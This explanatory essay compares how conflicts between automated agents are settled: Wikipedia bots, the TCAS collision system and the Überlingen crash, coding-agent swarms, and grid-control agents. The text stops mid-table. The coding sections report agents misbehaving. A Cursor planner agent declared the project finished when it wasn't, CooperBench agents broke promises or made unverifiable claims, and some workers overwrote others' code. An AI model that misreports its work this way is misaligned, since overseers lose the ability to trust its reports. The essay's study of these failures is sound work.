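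How long a conflict lasted depended mainly on how soon someone noticed it. Mathbot and FrescoBot clashed for two and a half years, but once somebody raised the matter on a talk page, fixing it took only a small change to Mathbot's lists. In 2016, CyberBot II was supposed to add archived copies to references with dead links, but a bug made it damage the references, which AnomieBOT then repaired. The two bots reverted each other 396 times on 15 pages, including 41 times in four days on an article about the foreign relations of the Central African Republic. When editors complained, CyberBot II's operator switched it off, fixed the bug and restarted it.

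In another case, the bots had received incompatible instructions. Editors had agreed to rename a category of video games, and an administrator told Cydebot to move the articles to the new name. But the administrator forgot to update a page that RussBot relied on, so RussBot moved them all back. RussBot's operator spotted the mistake, corrected the page and suggested a change to Cydebot that would prevent a repeat.

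All these operators agreed about what Wikipedia should look like, so they had little to bargain over. A second dispute about Mathbot was harder to settle. Its lists linked to redirects and to pages that only list several meanings of a term, and Wikipedia's guidelines discourage both kinds of link. Other bots replaced the links, and Mathbot restored them. Its operator wanted an exception because the lists helped mathematics editors coordinate their work. The other side thought such working lists didn't belong among the articles.

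Dozens of people joined the debate, which ran to 17,500 words over two months. They agreed that Mathbot would follow the guidelines in the public lists and keep separate working lists elsewhere on the site. Both sides got the main thing they wanted, but reaching the agreement took far more work than reprogramming a bot does.

Editors can also keep bots off a page, without settling who is right, by adding an opt-out tag to the page's code. The tag can exclude all bots or only those it names, but it works only if the operator has built the bot to look for it. It suits bots that are useful on most pages but cause trouble on a few. It would be a poor defence against vandalism, because a vandal could use it to keep out the bots that repair the damage.

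Wikipedia prevents many conflicts by requiring bots to get approval in advance. On the English edition, an operator must describe a specific task to the Bot Approvals Group, a committee that includes programmers and other editors. Anyone can raise objections, and the operator has to answer them before the bot may edit articles. Addbot's operator applied to remove the language links and got approval within two days. He also sought permission from the other language editions.

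Operators remain responsible for their bots after approval. If an operator ignores complaints about a bot, the group can withdraw its approval, and any administrator can temporarily block a bot that malfunctions or goes beyond its approved task. A block is a much quicker and easier form of escalation than a request for comment. It stops the damage immediately, and the administrator doesn't have to decide what the bot should do instead.

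These safeguards work less well when the people behind the bots dislike each other. In 2023, a dispute about a bot that corrected errors in the code of Wikipedia's pages reached the Arbitration Committee. An administrator thought the bot wasted resources and broke pages, while its operator thought the administrator was holding up important repairs. According to JPxG, the administrator also mocked the operator's username, which was not in the Latin alphabet. During the case, the operator was discovered to be a previously banned troll, and he lost his account. The committee still removed the administrator's powers, because it was ruling on the administrator's conduct and not the value of the bot's edits.

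## Two aircraft on a collision course

The crews of two airliners on a collision course may have less than a minute to settle the conflict. Normally an air traffic controller prevents this by watching both aircraft on radar and telling the crews which heights to fly at. The controller has authority over both crews, much as a common manager has over two departments. If the controller misses a conflict, an onboard system called TCAS (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System) decides which aircraft should climb and which should descend.

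### How TCAS assigns the directions

A 2011 booklet by the FAA, the American aviation regulator, describes how the system works. The TCAS unit in each aircraft sends radio queries to nearby aircraft, and their transponders reply automatically. From the replies, the unit calculates each aircraft's distance, direction and height. It then divides the distance by the speed at which the gap is closing to estimate the time until they meet. For example, two aircraft 7 nautical miles apart and closing at 720 knots would meet in 7/720 of an hour, or 35 seconds.

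At cruising height, the pilots hear "traffic, traffic" about 48 seconds before the closest approach and start looking for the other aircraft. At about 35 seconds, they get a resolution advisory, an instruction such as "climb, climb" or "descend, descend". They have five seconds to respond and should then climb or descend at 1,500 feet a minute. At that rate, an aircraft covers 750 feet in the remaining 30 seconds, so if one climbs and the other descends, they could end up almost 1,500 feet apart vertically.

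The crews have little to bargain over, since neither cares much whether it climbs or descends. But if both aircraft climb, they may still collide. The two units therefore exchange messages once a second. Usually one unit detects the threat first, chooses a direction based on the two flight paths, and sends its choice to the other unit, which takes the opposite direction. Occasionally both units choose the same direction at the same moment. The unit on the aircraft with the higher numerical address then switches.

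The designers wrote this rule in advance, so the crews don't need to talk to each other. Engineers in the 1950s and 1960s had tried to build systems that needed no cooperation from the other aircraft. According to the FAA, one problem they couldn't overcome was that complementary manoeuvres require a reliable link between the two aircraft. The FAA also reports safety studies in which TCAS reduced near collisions by more than 90%, although it caused a few that would not otherwise have happened.

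An avoidance manoeuvre can also affect aircraft outside the conflict, because the next one above or below may be only 1,000 feet away. Early studies suggested that 90% of conflicts would require a height change of less than 300 feet. In service, aircraft often moved much further and disrupted the controllers' work, so the designers revised the system to issue fewer advisories and call for smaller manoeuvres.

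### The collision at Überlingen

Late on 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner with 69 people on board was flying from Moscow to Barcelona, and a Boeing cargo aircraft with two pilots was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. They were approaching each other at right angles over southern Germany, both at 36,000 feet and both under the same controller in Zurich. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigation bureau (BFU), reconstructs what happened from flight recorders, radar and the memory of the Tupolev's collision-avoidance (TCAS) unit.

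| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | Both crews hear "traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | The controller orders the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet |
| 36 | As he finishes speaking, TCAS issues "climb" in the Tupolev and "descend" in the Boeing |
| 29 | The controller repeats his order to the Tupolev |
| 22 | TCAS issues "increase descent" in the Boeing |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent by radio, but the controller doesn't hear it |
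| 8 | TCAS issues "increase climb" in the Tupolev |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people died. The Boeing's crew had followed its TCAS down, while the Tupolev's crew had followed the controller down.

The two TCAS units had issued compatible advisories. The Boeing was about 50 feet lower, so the units directed it to descend and the Tupolev to climb, without needing the tie-break. Simulations by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, showed that these first advisories would have separated the aircraft safely if both crews had followed them accurately.

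The controller's order alone would also have prevented the collision. The Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet by the time the aircraft collided, so it would have passed well below the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level. The danger arose because the two crews followed instructions from different sources.

| | Boeing follows TCAS and descends | Boeing keeps to the controller's assigned height |
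|---|---|---|
| Tupolev follows TCAS and climbs | Safe | Probably safe, but with less room |
| Tupolev follows the controller and descends | Collision | Safe |

The Tupolev's crew noticed the contradiction immediately. The copilot pointed out that TCAS was telling them to climb, and the instructor in command replied, "He is guiding us down." The copilot raised it again 8 seconds before the collision, but he had no official role on that flight and nobody responded. The BFU suggests that the instructor may have trusted controllers more than TCAS, or may not have known that the other aircraft would normally receive the opposite advisory. None of the crew had practised with TCAS in a simulator.

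The controller's order also came seven seconds before the advisory, and the Tupolev was already starting to descend when TCAS called for a climb. The BFU believes the crew would have obeyed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first. The crew's discussion then delayed its reply to the controller, so he repeated the order, which reassured the pilots that descending was correct. He also told them that the other aircraft was ahead to their right, when it was to their left.

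### What the controller didn't know

The controller had only three aircraft to look after, and the BFU thought one person could have handled them safely. His difficulties came more from several things going wrong at once than from the long queue of decisions that an overloaded manager faces. A colleague had gone to rest, which the company had tolerated at night for years. A delayed Airbus then needed guidance to Friedrichshafen, so he had to work at a second screen on a different radio frequency.

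Technicians were also modifying the control centre's systems that night. They had switched off the main telephone lines, and the backup system had a fault. The controller tried seven times to phone Friedrichshafen about the Airbus. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the two aircraft converging and tried eleven times to phone Zurich, without getting through. The technical work had also disabled a visual warning that would have alerted the controller about two and a half minutes before the collision, and he didn't know it was off. He would have had to order the descent at least a minute earlier to keep the aircraft the required distance apart.

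Once the controller noticed the conflict, he had no quick way to learn what TCAS had told the crews to do. The equipment could send advisories to the ground automatically, but nobody had activated that link. His radar picture refreshed every 12 seconds. The update 20 seconds before the collision showed the Boeing 100 feet below its assigned height, which was within the normal tolerance. By the next update, with 8 seconds left, he had seen the Tupolev start to descend, thought he had solved the problem, and was already dealing with the Airbus.

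Communication by radio was also slow. The Boeing's crew reported its descent 23 seconds after the advisory, because the copilot had been out of his seat when it came, leaving the captain to fly alone, and the controller was using the frequency to talk to the Tupolev. Both pilots started speaking at once, which made the beginning of the report unintelligible, and a call from the Airbus drowned out the rest.

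Under international rules, controllers were already not supposed to try to change an aircraft's path after its pilot had reported a TCAS manoeuvre. The rule didn't apply at Überlingen because the controller had given both orders before the report came. Skyguide, the Swiss company that ran the control centre, accepted the criticism of its training and safety management, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*.

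### Manuals that gave different answers

In principle, the pilots should have known in advance which instruction took precedence. But the documents available to them conflicted, and some contradicted themselves.

The operating procedures of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets standards for air travel, let pilots use their "best judgement and full authority" to resolve a conflict. A different ICAO document warned pilots never to manoeuvre against an advisory, but the warning was in an annex mainly about technical specifications. The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control, which could suggest that controllers came first, yet it also required pilots to follow an advisory that contradicted a controller.

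The Tupolev's flight manual had the same problem. It described the controller's instructions and keeping a lookout as the most important protection against a collision, and it listed the response to a climb advisory as a recommendation. But elsewhere it prohibited any manoeuvre contrary to an advisory. The Boeing's crew had clearer instructions never to manoeuvre in the direction opposite to an advisory. In 1998, European regulators had published explicit guidance telling pilots to follow TCAS if they received contradictory instructions, but it had no legal force for either crew.

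A near miss in Japan had exposed the problem 17 months earlier. In January 2001, a controller ordered one of two Japan Airlines jets to descend while its TCAS was instructing the crew to climb. The crew followed the controller, and the other jet also descended, as its own TCAS had instructed. They narrowly avoided a collision in daylight, when pilots can judge another aircraft's position at close range. The Überlingen crews were flying on a dark night and could see the other aircraft's lights but couldn't reliably judge its height or path.

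### A rule for which instruction wins

In October 2002, the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow a resolution advisory, even if a controller had given a contrary instruction before, during or after it, unless following it was too dangerous. ICAO's procedures now contain this rule, as does FAA guidance. The FAA also allows pilots to disregard an advisory if they can definitely see the other aircraft and keep clear of it, but a crew that does so takes responsibility for keeping the aircraft apart.

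A rule that always put the controller first would also have prevented the Überlingen collision, since the Boeing would have stayed level. But TCAS issues an advisory only when normal separation has already failed, perhaps because the controller hasn't noticed the conflict. TCAS also updates its calculations every second and coordinates the two aircraft, whereas a controller may be looking at radar data that is several seconds old. Asking the controller to confirm an advisory would use up much of the time left to act on it.

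Warnings about the ground or about wind shear, a sudden change in the wind, in turn take priority over TCAS's spoken advisories, because avoiding another aircraft doesn't help if the pilots then fly into a mountain.

The FAA tells controllers not to contradict an advisory once a crew reports that it is following one. From then until the conflict is over, controllers are not responsible for keeping that aircraft the standard distance from others. In 2004 the BFU also asked ICAO to develop a way to send advisories to controllers automatically, which would reduce their dependence on the crew's report.

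The system can also sometimes recover when a crew disobeys. The version at Überlingen could reverse its advisories, but only after the aircraft's heights differed by more than 100 feet in the new direction. The two aircraft descended almost together and never met that condition. Engineers had already developed a modification that, in Eurocontrol's simulation, would have reversed the advisories and separated the aircraft if the Boeing's crew had obeyed. Version 7.1 of TCAS, which standards bodies approved in 2008 and which is now mandatory in European airspace, permits reversals in more of these situations.

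Crews don't always comply. *TCAS II version 7.1*, an aviation safety article, reports that monitoring in Europe found many cases of pilots responding wrongly to the advisory "adjust vertical speed, adjust". They were supposed to climb or descend more slowly and did the opposite. The FAA describes these errors as occasional. Both descriptions can be true when a system issues many advisories, so we can't infer much from them about the overall compliance rate. These pilots probably misunderstood the advisory rather than choosing to obey someone else, and version 7.1 replaced the wording with "level off, level off".

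Pilots may also respond late to an advisory because they are reluctant to depart from a controller's clearance or fear an official inquiry afterwards, according to FAA guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation. Unnecessary advisories may also make pilots trust later ones less. A newer system, ACAS X, should produce fewer of them, according to ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV*. It is fully compatible with TCAS 7.1, which matters because aircraft with the new system will keep meeting aircraft with the old one.

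### Robots that choose who yields

The tie-break on aircraft addresses doesn't depend on which aircraft is better placed to climb. That hardly matters if both directions are safe, but an arbitrary rule can be wasteful when one side loses much more by yielding than the other would, as the robot experiment by Sinishaw and colleagues shows.

In one example, two robots compete for the same goal, G, and the one that yields has to go to another goal, H. The team's time is the number of steps until both robots have arrived.

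| | Steps to G | Steps to H |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Robot 2 | 4 | 8 |

The fixed rule gives G to the robot with the lowest number, Robot 1, which arrives in 3 steps. Robot 2 needs 8 steps to reach H, so the team takes 8. When each robot's copy of the language model chose separately, both copies gave G to Robot 2. It arrived in 4 steps and Robot 1 reached H in 5, so the team took 5.

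The copies could have disagreed. The payoffs shown to the models counted the outcome as 10 steps if each copy named its own robot, and as 11 if each named the other. These figures were set as penalties and did not result from crashes. In the simulation, robots that disagreed waited one step and chose again. If they still disagreed, they waited another step and a random draw decided.

The researchers ran 500 trials with each of seven models and repeated every trial with the fixed rule. The averages below leave out trials that the robots failed to finish within 100 steps.

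| Model | Agreed at first attempt | Needed a random draw | Average steps, fixed rule | Average steps, models choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 99.0% | 0.0% | 14.06 | 13.78 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 96.6% | 0.3% | 14.37 | 13.74 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 95.9% | 0.9% | 18.13 | 15.37 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 90.9% | 0.9% | 16.21 | 14.77 |
| Phi-4 14B | 90.2% | 0.6% | 15.26 | 14.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 70.7% | 9.3% | 18.16 | 17.07 |
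| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.6% | 16.3% | 18.26 | 17.36 |

The best possible assignment of goals would have taken 13.17 steps on average, so the two Gemma models came close. Across all seven models, the number of unfinished trials fell from 37 to 9. But with each model, some trials took longer than under the fixed rule, and Llama 3.2 3B reached the best possible result in 135 trials, compared with 145 under the rule.

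Even Llama 3.1 8B, whose copies disagreed at the first attempt in about 39% of conflicts, beat the fixed rule on average. Each disagreement set the robots back only a step or two. For aircraft with 35 seconds left, even a 1% failure rate would be much more worrying, unless something else reliably caught the failures. All seven models were small enough to run locally, and stronger ones may agree more often.

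A better fixed rule might have done as well as the models. The robots all had the same table of distances, so they could have given the contested goal to whichever robot let the team finish soonest, with ties going to the lowest number. In the illustrated case, that rule also takes 5 steps, and robots that apply it to the same data can't disagree. TCAS works similarly, in that its units choose directions from the flight paths and use the addresses only if their choices clash.

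## Coding agents at work on one codebase

A coding agent is a language model that can read and edit a program's files and run its tests. When several agents build one program, each usually works on its own copy of the code and then merges its changes into the shared version. Git, the standard tool for this, combines the changes automatically if they are in different places. If two agents rewrote the same lines, Git reports a merge conflict, and somebody has to decide what those lines will be. Changes that merge cleanly can still fail to work together, for instance because one agent renamed a function that another agent's new code uses.

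Coding agents have more time than pilots to settle conflicts, and they often work for the same principal. Cursor, which makes software for programming with AI, first gave its agents a rule for claiming tasks and later put some agents in charge of others.

### Twenty agents and one lock

In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, the company's Wilson Lin describes an early design in which all agents were equals. Each agent read a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status. The file had a lock that only one agent could hold at a time, so that two agents couldn't claim the same task.

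Twenty of Cursor's agents, sharing a file protected by a lock, got about as much done as two or three. *Towards self-driving codebases*, a later and fuller account by Lin, puts the figure at one to three. A lock can limit output this way even when it works properly. For example, if each agent takes ten minutes over a task and holds the lock for four of them, the group can finish at most one task every four minutes, or 2.5 in ten minutes, however many agents it has. Cursor's agents also held the lock for too long or forgot to release it, and some crashed while holding it. Others changed the file without taking the lock. More detailed prompts didn't help.

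Cursor then tried optimistic concurrency control. Any agent could read the file freely, but the system rejected an agent's update if the file had changed since that agent last read it. This was simpler and more robust, since no agent could block the others by failing to release a lock. But the agents now avoided hard problems in favor of small, safe changes, and they worked for long periods without making progress.

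Lin blames the lack of hierarchy, which left no agent responsible for the project as a whole. Long tasks are also more exposed to interference. If there is a 30% chance each hour that another agent changes code a task depends on, a one-hour task has a 70% chance of finishing undisturbed, and an eight-hour task about 6%.

A better tool might have fixed the trouble with claims. *Before the Pull Request* (Sarkar, 2026) tested a log that agents can add to but not alter, whose copies always end up identical. With it, the share of work that repeated a teammate's task fell from 78% to zero, and useful output more than tripled. A tracker based on an ordinary file lost entries when agents wrote at the same time. These results come from the log's own developer. They also concern duplicated work, so they don't show whether agents of equal status would take on the hard tasks.

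### Planners and workers

Cursor next gave the agents different roles. A planner set out the work, an executor handed tasks to workers, and a judge decided at the end whether to run another round. This solved many of the coordination problems, but every round had to wait for the slowest worker, and the plan couldn't adapt to problems that came up midway.

The company then combined the planner and the executor in one agent that ran continuously. That agent had to plan, hand out tasks, check on workers, review code and merge the results. It began to pause at random, do the workers' jobs itself and declare the project finished when it wasn't. Lin concluded that the agent had too many roles at once.

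In the design Cursor settled on, a root planner is responsible for the whole project and writes no code. It can hand part of the project to a subplanner, which can divide its part again. Each worker takes one task, works on its own copy of the code and doesn't communicate with other workers. When it finishes, it reports its work and any concerns to the planner. The planner is therefore a shared principal for the workers, and it tries to prevent conflicts by dividing the work in advance. One such system spent a week building a web browser and peaked at about 1,000 commits (saved sets of changes) an hour.

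Cursor also learned to tolerate some errors. When it required every commit to be correct, a single typo could halt the system because many agents rushed to fix it and got in each other's way. After it relaxed this rule, other agents soon fixed the errors that got through, and the error rate stayed low and stable. Lin suggests a clean-up before each release to fix the rest.

### One gate for hundreds of workers

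At first, Cursor also had an integrator, an agent that checked all the workers' output and resolved merge conflicts. With hundreds of workers and one integrator, work piled up, as the queue formula for a busy manager would predict. Cursor removed the integrator and let the workers merge their own changes. According to Lin's first post, the workers could already handle conflicts themselves.

Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* reports a different result from a newer system, which peaks at about 1,000 commits a second. To resolve a conflict properly, a worker would have to stop and learn what the other agent was trying to do. Instead, workers overwrote the other agent's change or abandoned their own. Cursor now has a neutral agent arbitrate merge conflicts for everyone involved. This arbitrator should be less of a bottleneck than the integrator because it sees only the conflicting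 changes.

Planners can also conflict. Two of them sometimes kept changing the same files back and forth because they were working from different designs, and merging their lines of code could not resolve the difference. Cursor now has planners record their decisions in shared design documents, and code that depends on a decision cites the document. When two planners have unknowingly contradicted each other, a reconciler merges their documents, and the citations show which code has to change.

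The company compared its old and new systems by having each build a copy of SQLite, a widely used database, from the 835-page SQLite manual. Both had the same models and time limit. The difference was most striking with the model Grok 4.5.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Running time | Under 2 hours, then paused | 4 hours |
| Merge conflicts | More than 70,000 | Fewer than 1,000 |
| Conflicts in the most contested file | 7,771 | 47 |
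| Separate components in the program | 54 | 9 |

After four hours, the new system passed between 73% and 85% of the tests, depending on the models, while the old one passed between 11% and 77%.

Both systems had planners and workers, so this comparison can't tell us whether that arrangement does better than a group of equals. The results do show that agents in a hierarchy can still produce tens of thousands of conflicts. The new system also differed from the old in many ways at once, so we can't tell which change mattered most. The two earlier posts contain no controlled comparison, because Cursor changed its models and prompts along with the agents' roles. All three posts are Cursor's accounts of its own work.

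### Which lines, and what the code should do

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, January 2026) compares agents that work together with agents that work alone. Its 652 tasks are based on 12 open-source programs, and each task consists of two compatible features that affect overlapping code. In the cooperative version, two agents each build one feature on separate copies of the code and can message each other at any time. In the solo version, one agent builds both features. In either version, a task counts as a success only if the final code passes the tests for both features.

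| Model | One agent builds both features | Two agents build one each |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% |

The researchers also ran the cooperative version without messages. With a plain git merge, pairs of GPT-5 agents succeeded in 20% of tasks when they could communicate and 14% when they couldn't. Once the researchers added two more methods of combining conflicting changes, both rates were 28%. Communication mostly prevented conflicts that the merging tools could have resolved, and messages took up as much as a fifth of the agents' steps.

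In one case, two agents had to extend a function that sorts items into groups, such as users by city. The first was adding a setting for whether "CA" and "ca" count as different cities, and the second a setting that reverses the order of the groups. Both had to edit the line that lists the function's settings. They exchanged more than 3,000 words in ten messages, almost entirely about which lines each would edit. The first setting should have been off by default, but the second agent reported it as on, and neither noticed the discrepancy.

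Khatua and colleagues distinguish spatial coordination, which is agreement about which lines each agent edits, from semantic coordination, which is agreement about what the code should do. Spatial coordination is easier to check because an agent only has to see whether two ranges of line numbers overlap. To check semantic coordination, an agent has to understand its partner's feature well enough to see how that feature might affect its own.

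The researchers examined 50 failures by hand. In 42% of them, one agent had clearly explained its plan and the other carried on as if it hadn't. In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised, or made claims its partner couldn't check. The other 26% were breakdowns in communication, such as unanswered questions. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) quotes an agent warning its partner not to add a piece of code that the first agent was already writing. The partner replied that it would add the complete section, including that piece.

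A few pairs negotiated successfully. Typically, one agent proposed options that spelled out what each would do, and the other picked one. This made the choice simple, and both knew exactly what they had agreed to.

In the version of the study published in October, Khatua and colleagues report that pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks under the same constraints, compared with three out of ten for agents, so dividing the work need not cause so many failures. Even when each agent could build its own feature alone, the best models failed about half the time as a pair. In a small test on 46 tasks, success fell from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four.

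### Requests from different people

The agents in *CooperBench* knew that they had a partner, but in a large company, two programmers may each send an agent to change the same code without knowing about each other. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, November 2026) studies this situation. The researchers wrote 155 pairs of requests, each with a solution that satisfies both people. In Anthropic's experiment, by contrast, three agents on one server received incompatible instructions.

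The study calls 85 of the pairs contradictory, because each request on its own leads to code that clashes with the other's. For example, one person wants a function to reject names with non-English letters, and another wants it to accept names with dots. A single function can do both, but if two agents each rewrite it for their own request, their versions won't fit together. The other 70 pairs are complementary, meaning each agent's code relies on the other's. One agent might write a function that returns a list while the other's code expects a dictionary, a different data format.

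The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.8 on 50 contradictory and 35 complementary pairs of requests. Costs are based on the tokens (pieces of text) the agents processed, relative to a single agent given both requests.

| Arrangement | Contradictory: success | Cost | Complementary: success | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent gets both requests | 62% | 1.00 | 86% | 1.00 |
| One agent gets both and delegates each to a subagent | 58% | 1.58 | 77% | 1.18 |
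| Second agent starts from the first one's finished code | 54% | 1.18 | 77% | 1.12 |
| Both work at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 1.17 | 57% | 1.14 |
| Both know they have a peer | 26% | 1.14 | 60% | 1.21 |
| Both can send messages | 20% | 1.42 | 63% | 1.43 |
| Both must announce and reconcile changes | 22% | 1.63 | 71% | 1.43 |
| Both can send messages and see each other's request | 56% | 2.74 | 83% | 1.31 |

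In most of the contradictory failures among agents working simultaneously, each agent's code passed its own tests but the two halves didn't fit together, so making the individual agents better programmers wouldn't necessarily help. Letting agents debug against the tests for their own request raised success only to 38%, while a single agent with both requests and both sets of tests reached 98%. The gap between one agent and two working simultaneously also appeared with all three open-weight models the researchers tried, each in two agent programs.

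The agents discussed the right things, and they reached a concrete agreement about names, formats or who would edit what in 59% of contradictory conversations and 74% of complementary ones. But they timed their communication badly, checking for messages mainly at the start and end of their work. Recipients never read about a third of messages, and they read fewer than a quarter before making their first edit.

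Agents that could see each other's requests agreed on who would own the contested code in 85% of contradictory conversations, and merge conflicts fell from 67% of runs to 18%. Runs with an agreed owner succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for runs without one, though agents may also have found it easier to agree in simpler cases. In 15% of the conversations, one agent did all the work and the other withdrew.

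On contradictory requests, taking turns was nearly as successful and used far fewer resources. The second agent didn't need to negotiate, because it could build on the first one's finished code. But each agent has to wait for those ahead of it, so the last in a queue of a hundred would wait for 99 others. Agents taking turns could also overwrite each other's work. They did this more when they could see the history of earlier edits, apparently because they mistook the other agent's code for a failed attempt at their own task. A record of who did what helped Shasta County's ranchers cooperate, but these agents often misread theirs.

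The researchers chose requests that interact, so their results don't measure how often such conflicts arise in practice. They also tested only two agents at a time.

### Swarms that hardly share files

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes much larger groups. Each swarm of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to create a text-based fantasy game. Every agent had its own virtual machine, and the swarm shared a forum and a code repository. Agents submitted code as pull requests, which are proposals to merge a set of changes.

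In Anthropic's test, the share of pull requests that agents merged fell as swarms grew, most steeply for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the earliest models tested. In swarms of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, but they merged few of them. Their changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Three newer models, Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Sonnet 5, merged most of the pull requests they opened.

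A second measure, code sharing, is the proportion of code in an agent's files that other agents wrote, with more weight given to files in which the agent wrote a larger part. An agent that wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another would score 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.18, while an agent that wrote half of each would score 0.5. Typical agents running two of the newer models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, wrote nearly all of the code in their own files, which suggests that they had few conflicts because they hardly worked together. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high share of merged changes with relatively high code sharing.

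Giving each agent separate files is sensible if the parts of a project are independent. But a game's combat system has to fit with its map and characters, and if every agent stays in its own files, the work of connecting them may not get done. Similarly, when both agents yield the machine hour, the machine stands idle. Cursor's equal agents also avoided conflict, by choosing small tasks. In Mediratta and colleagues' study, some pairs failed because both agents avoided the contested code or each left the merging to the other.

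A high share of merged changes can therefore be a misleading sign of cooperation. The games don't show whether more sharing would have helped, because every model produced bad games that didn't run at human speed and had interfaces players could hardly understand.

Identical agents also tend to start on the same task. In an early version of the experiment, 18 of 30 agents created a branch, or separate line of work, with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Reasoning alike helped the robots in Sinishaw and colleagues' experiment because each copy worked out who should go where, but it leads to duplicated work when each copy considers only what it should do first. Anthropic also had agents work in parallel on a compiler, a program that turns source code into code a computer can run. They worked well while each could pick a different failing test. But when they tried to compile the Linux kernel,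 they all ran into the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote each other's fixes.

### Whether it helps to put one agent in charge

Anthropic also tried three different prompts for the game. The basic one told agents to form teams and work together. Another listed the teams to form, such as programmers and play testers. A third named one agent as chief executive and told the rest to take assignments from it. The choice made little difference, but the published figures for merging and code sharing average all three prompts, so they don't show whether having a chief executive had a small effect.

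Anthropic doesn't explain why the chief executive made so little difference, but one reason may be that the prompt gave one agent a title and told the others to obey, and doesn't seem to have changed what any of them could see or do. Cursor, by contrast, built its hierarchy into the system, so planners wrote no code and workers received only their own task. A chief executive that runs on the same model may also share the other agents' poor judgement about what makes a good game.

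Other comparisons give hierarchy mixed support. CooperBench (2026) reports, in results posted in May, that pairs of equal agents sharing a git repository succeeded in 51% of tasks, while a single agent succeeded in 56%. A team with a lead, a shared task list and a shared scratchpad succeeded in 61%. Without its protocol, the team succeeded in 62%, so the protocol had no measurable benefit. The lead, the task list and the scratchpad were introduced together, so any of them could explain the improvement.

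In Mediratta and colleagues' study, an agent that delegated both requests to subagents did far better than two agents working separately, but no better than an agent that did all the work itself, and clearly worse with the open-weight models. This suggests that the advantage came from one agent seeing both requests, and that giving orders added little. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) recommends that developers start with a lead agent and subagents, but warns that important details often get lost when they pass through the lead.

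Equal agents can also do well under rules that the software enforces. In *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents proposed rules after repeated problems, such as requiring a second agent to review any change to code that others depend on. Once the group approved a rule, the system assigned the reviewer and could block changes that lacked the required evidence. With these rules, pairs of equals solved 79% of the *CooperBench* tasks, excluding 183 that the researchers considered broken. That figure isn't comparable with the 61% for teams with a lead, which covers a different set of tasks. On 47 tasks where the same model also worked alone, the pairs solved 28 and the single agent 26, too small a difference to show that pairs are better.

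Du and colleagues also tested whether enforcement matters by giving the rules to new agents on a new project. The agents' programs behaved correctly in 25% of checks without inherited rules, 35% with the rules as text, and 41% when the software enforced them.

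## Two AI agents that control the same generators and batteries

A battery on an electricity network has to charge, discharge or stand idle at every moment, so a conflict over it can't wait the way a merge conflict between coding agents can. The companies that run local networks increasingly use several programs that control the same equipment for different purposes. One may be set to discharge a battery when grid power is expensive, and another to keep it full in case of a blackout. If nothing coordinates them, the battery follows whichever command arrived last.

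*From Modular ADMS to Plug-and-Play Ops* (Reiman and Mukherjee, 2026) describes precedence rules that would prevent this, for example by assigning each device or each time of day to one program. But under these rules only one program controls a device at a time, which makes it hard to balance the two aims. A central program could weigh all the aims together, but it would have to know every program's aims and put them on a common scale.

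Reiman and Mukherjee work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US Department of Energy research centre. In April 2026, the laboratory published *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources*, a paper on an experiment in which two AI agents tried to agree on the settings themselves.

### Three methods for one hour

The simulated network had two diesel generators, three solar installations and two batteries. The cost agent's goal was to supply electricity as cheaply as possible, and the resilience agent's goal was to save diesel and charge the batteries. Both ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers picked the 19th hour of the day because the agents disagreed at that hour about both the generators and the batteries.

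| | Diesel generators | Batteries |
|---|---|---|
| Cost agent's ideal | Produce 600 kW | Discharge at 337.5 kW |
| Resilience agent's ideal | Off | Charge at 337.5 kW |
| Midpoint | Produce 300 kW | Idle |
| Deal in one bargaining trial | Off | Discharge at 235 kW |

Neither agent had to tell the other its objective. Each had one tool that calculated its ideal settings and another for making concessions. The agent chose how far to move towards the latest compromise, and the second tool found the settings that would harm its objective least.

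In direct bargaining, the agents sent each other offers until they agreed. In mediation, a third agent collected their proposals and suggested compromises, giving more weight to whichever agent had been more flexible. In the fixed procedure, a formula replaced the mediator, and its last compromise took effect if the agents hadn't agreed after ten rounds.

The researchers ran 20 trials and showed one randomly chosen trial for each method. The agents agreed in 5 rounds when they bargained directly and in 9 with the mediator. With the fixed procedure, they had not agreed after 10. The cost agent kept asking to discharge the batteries, and the resilience agent kept asking to charge them. The resilience agent also lowered its flexibility setting from 0.3 to 0.02. One trial per method isn't enough to show which is usually fastest.

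The choice of method had less effect on the settlements, which were close together on average, with little diesel and a modest discharge from the batteries. Both agents did better than they would have at the midpoint between their ideals. In the bargaining trial in the table, for example, total output was 235 kW, compared with 300 kW at the midpoint. The resilience agent gained from the lower total because its objective counts a kilowatt from either source equally. The cost agent gained because its objective gives more weight to battery power than to diesel.

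The study scores each agent from 0, for the worst possible outcome, to 1, for its ideal.

| Method | Cost agent | Resilience agent |
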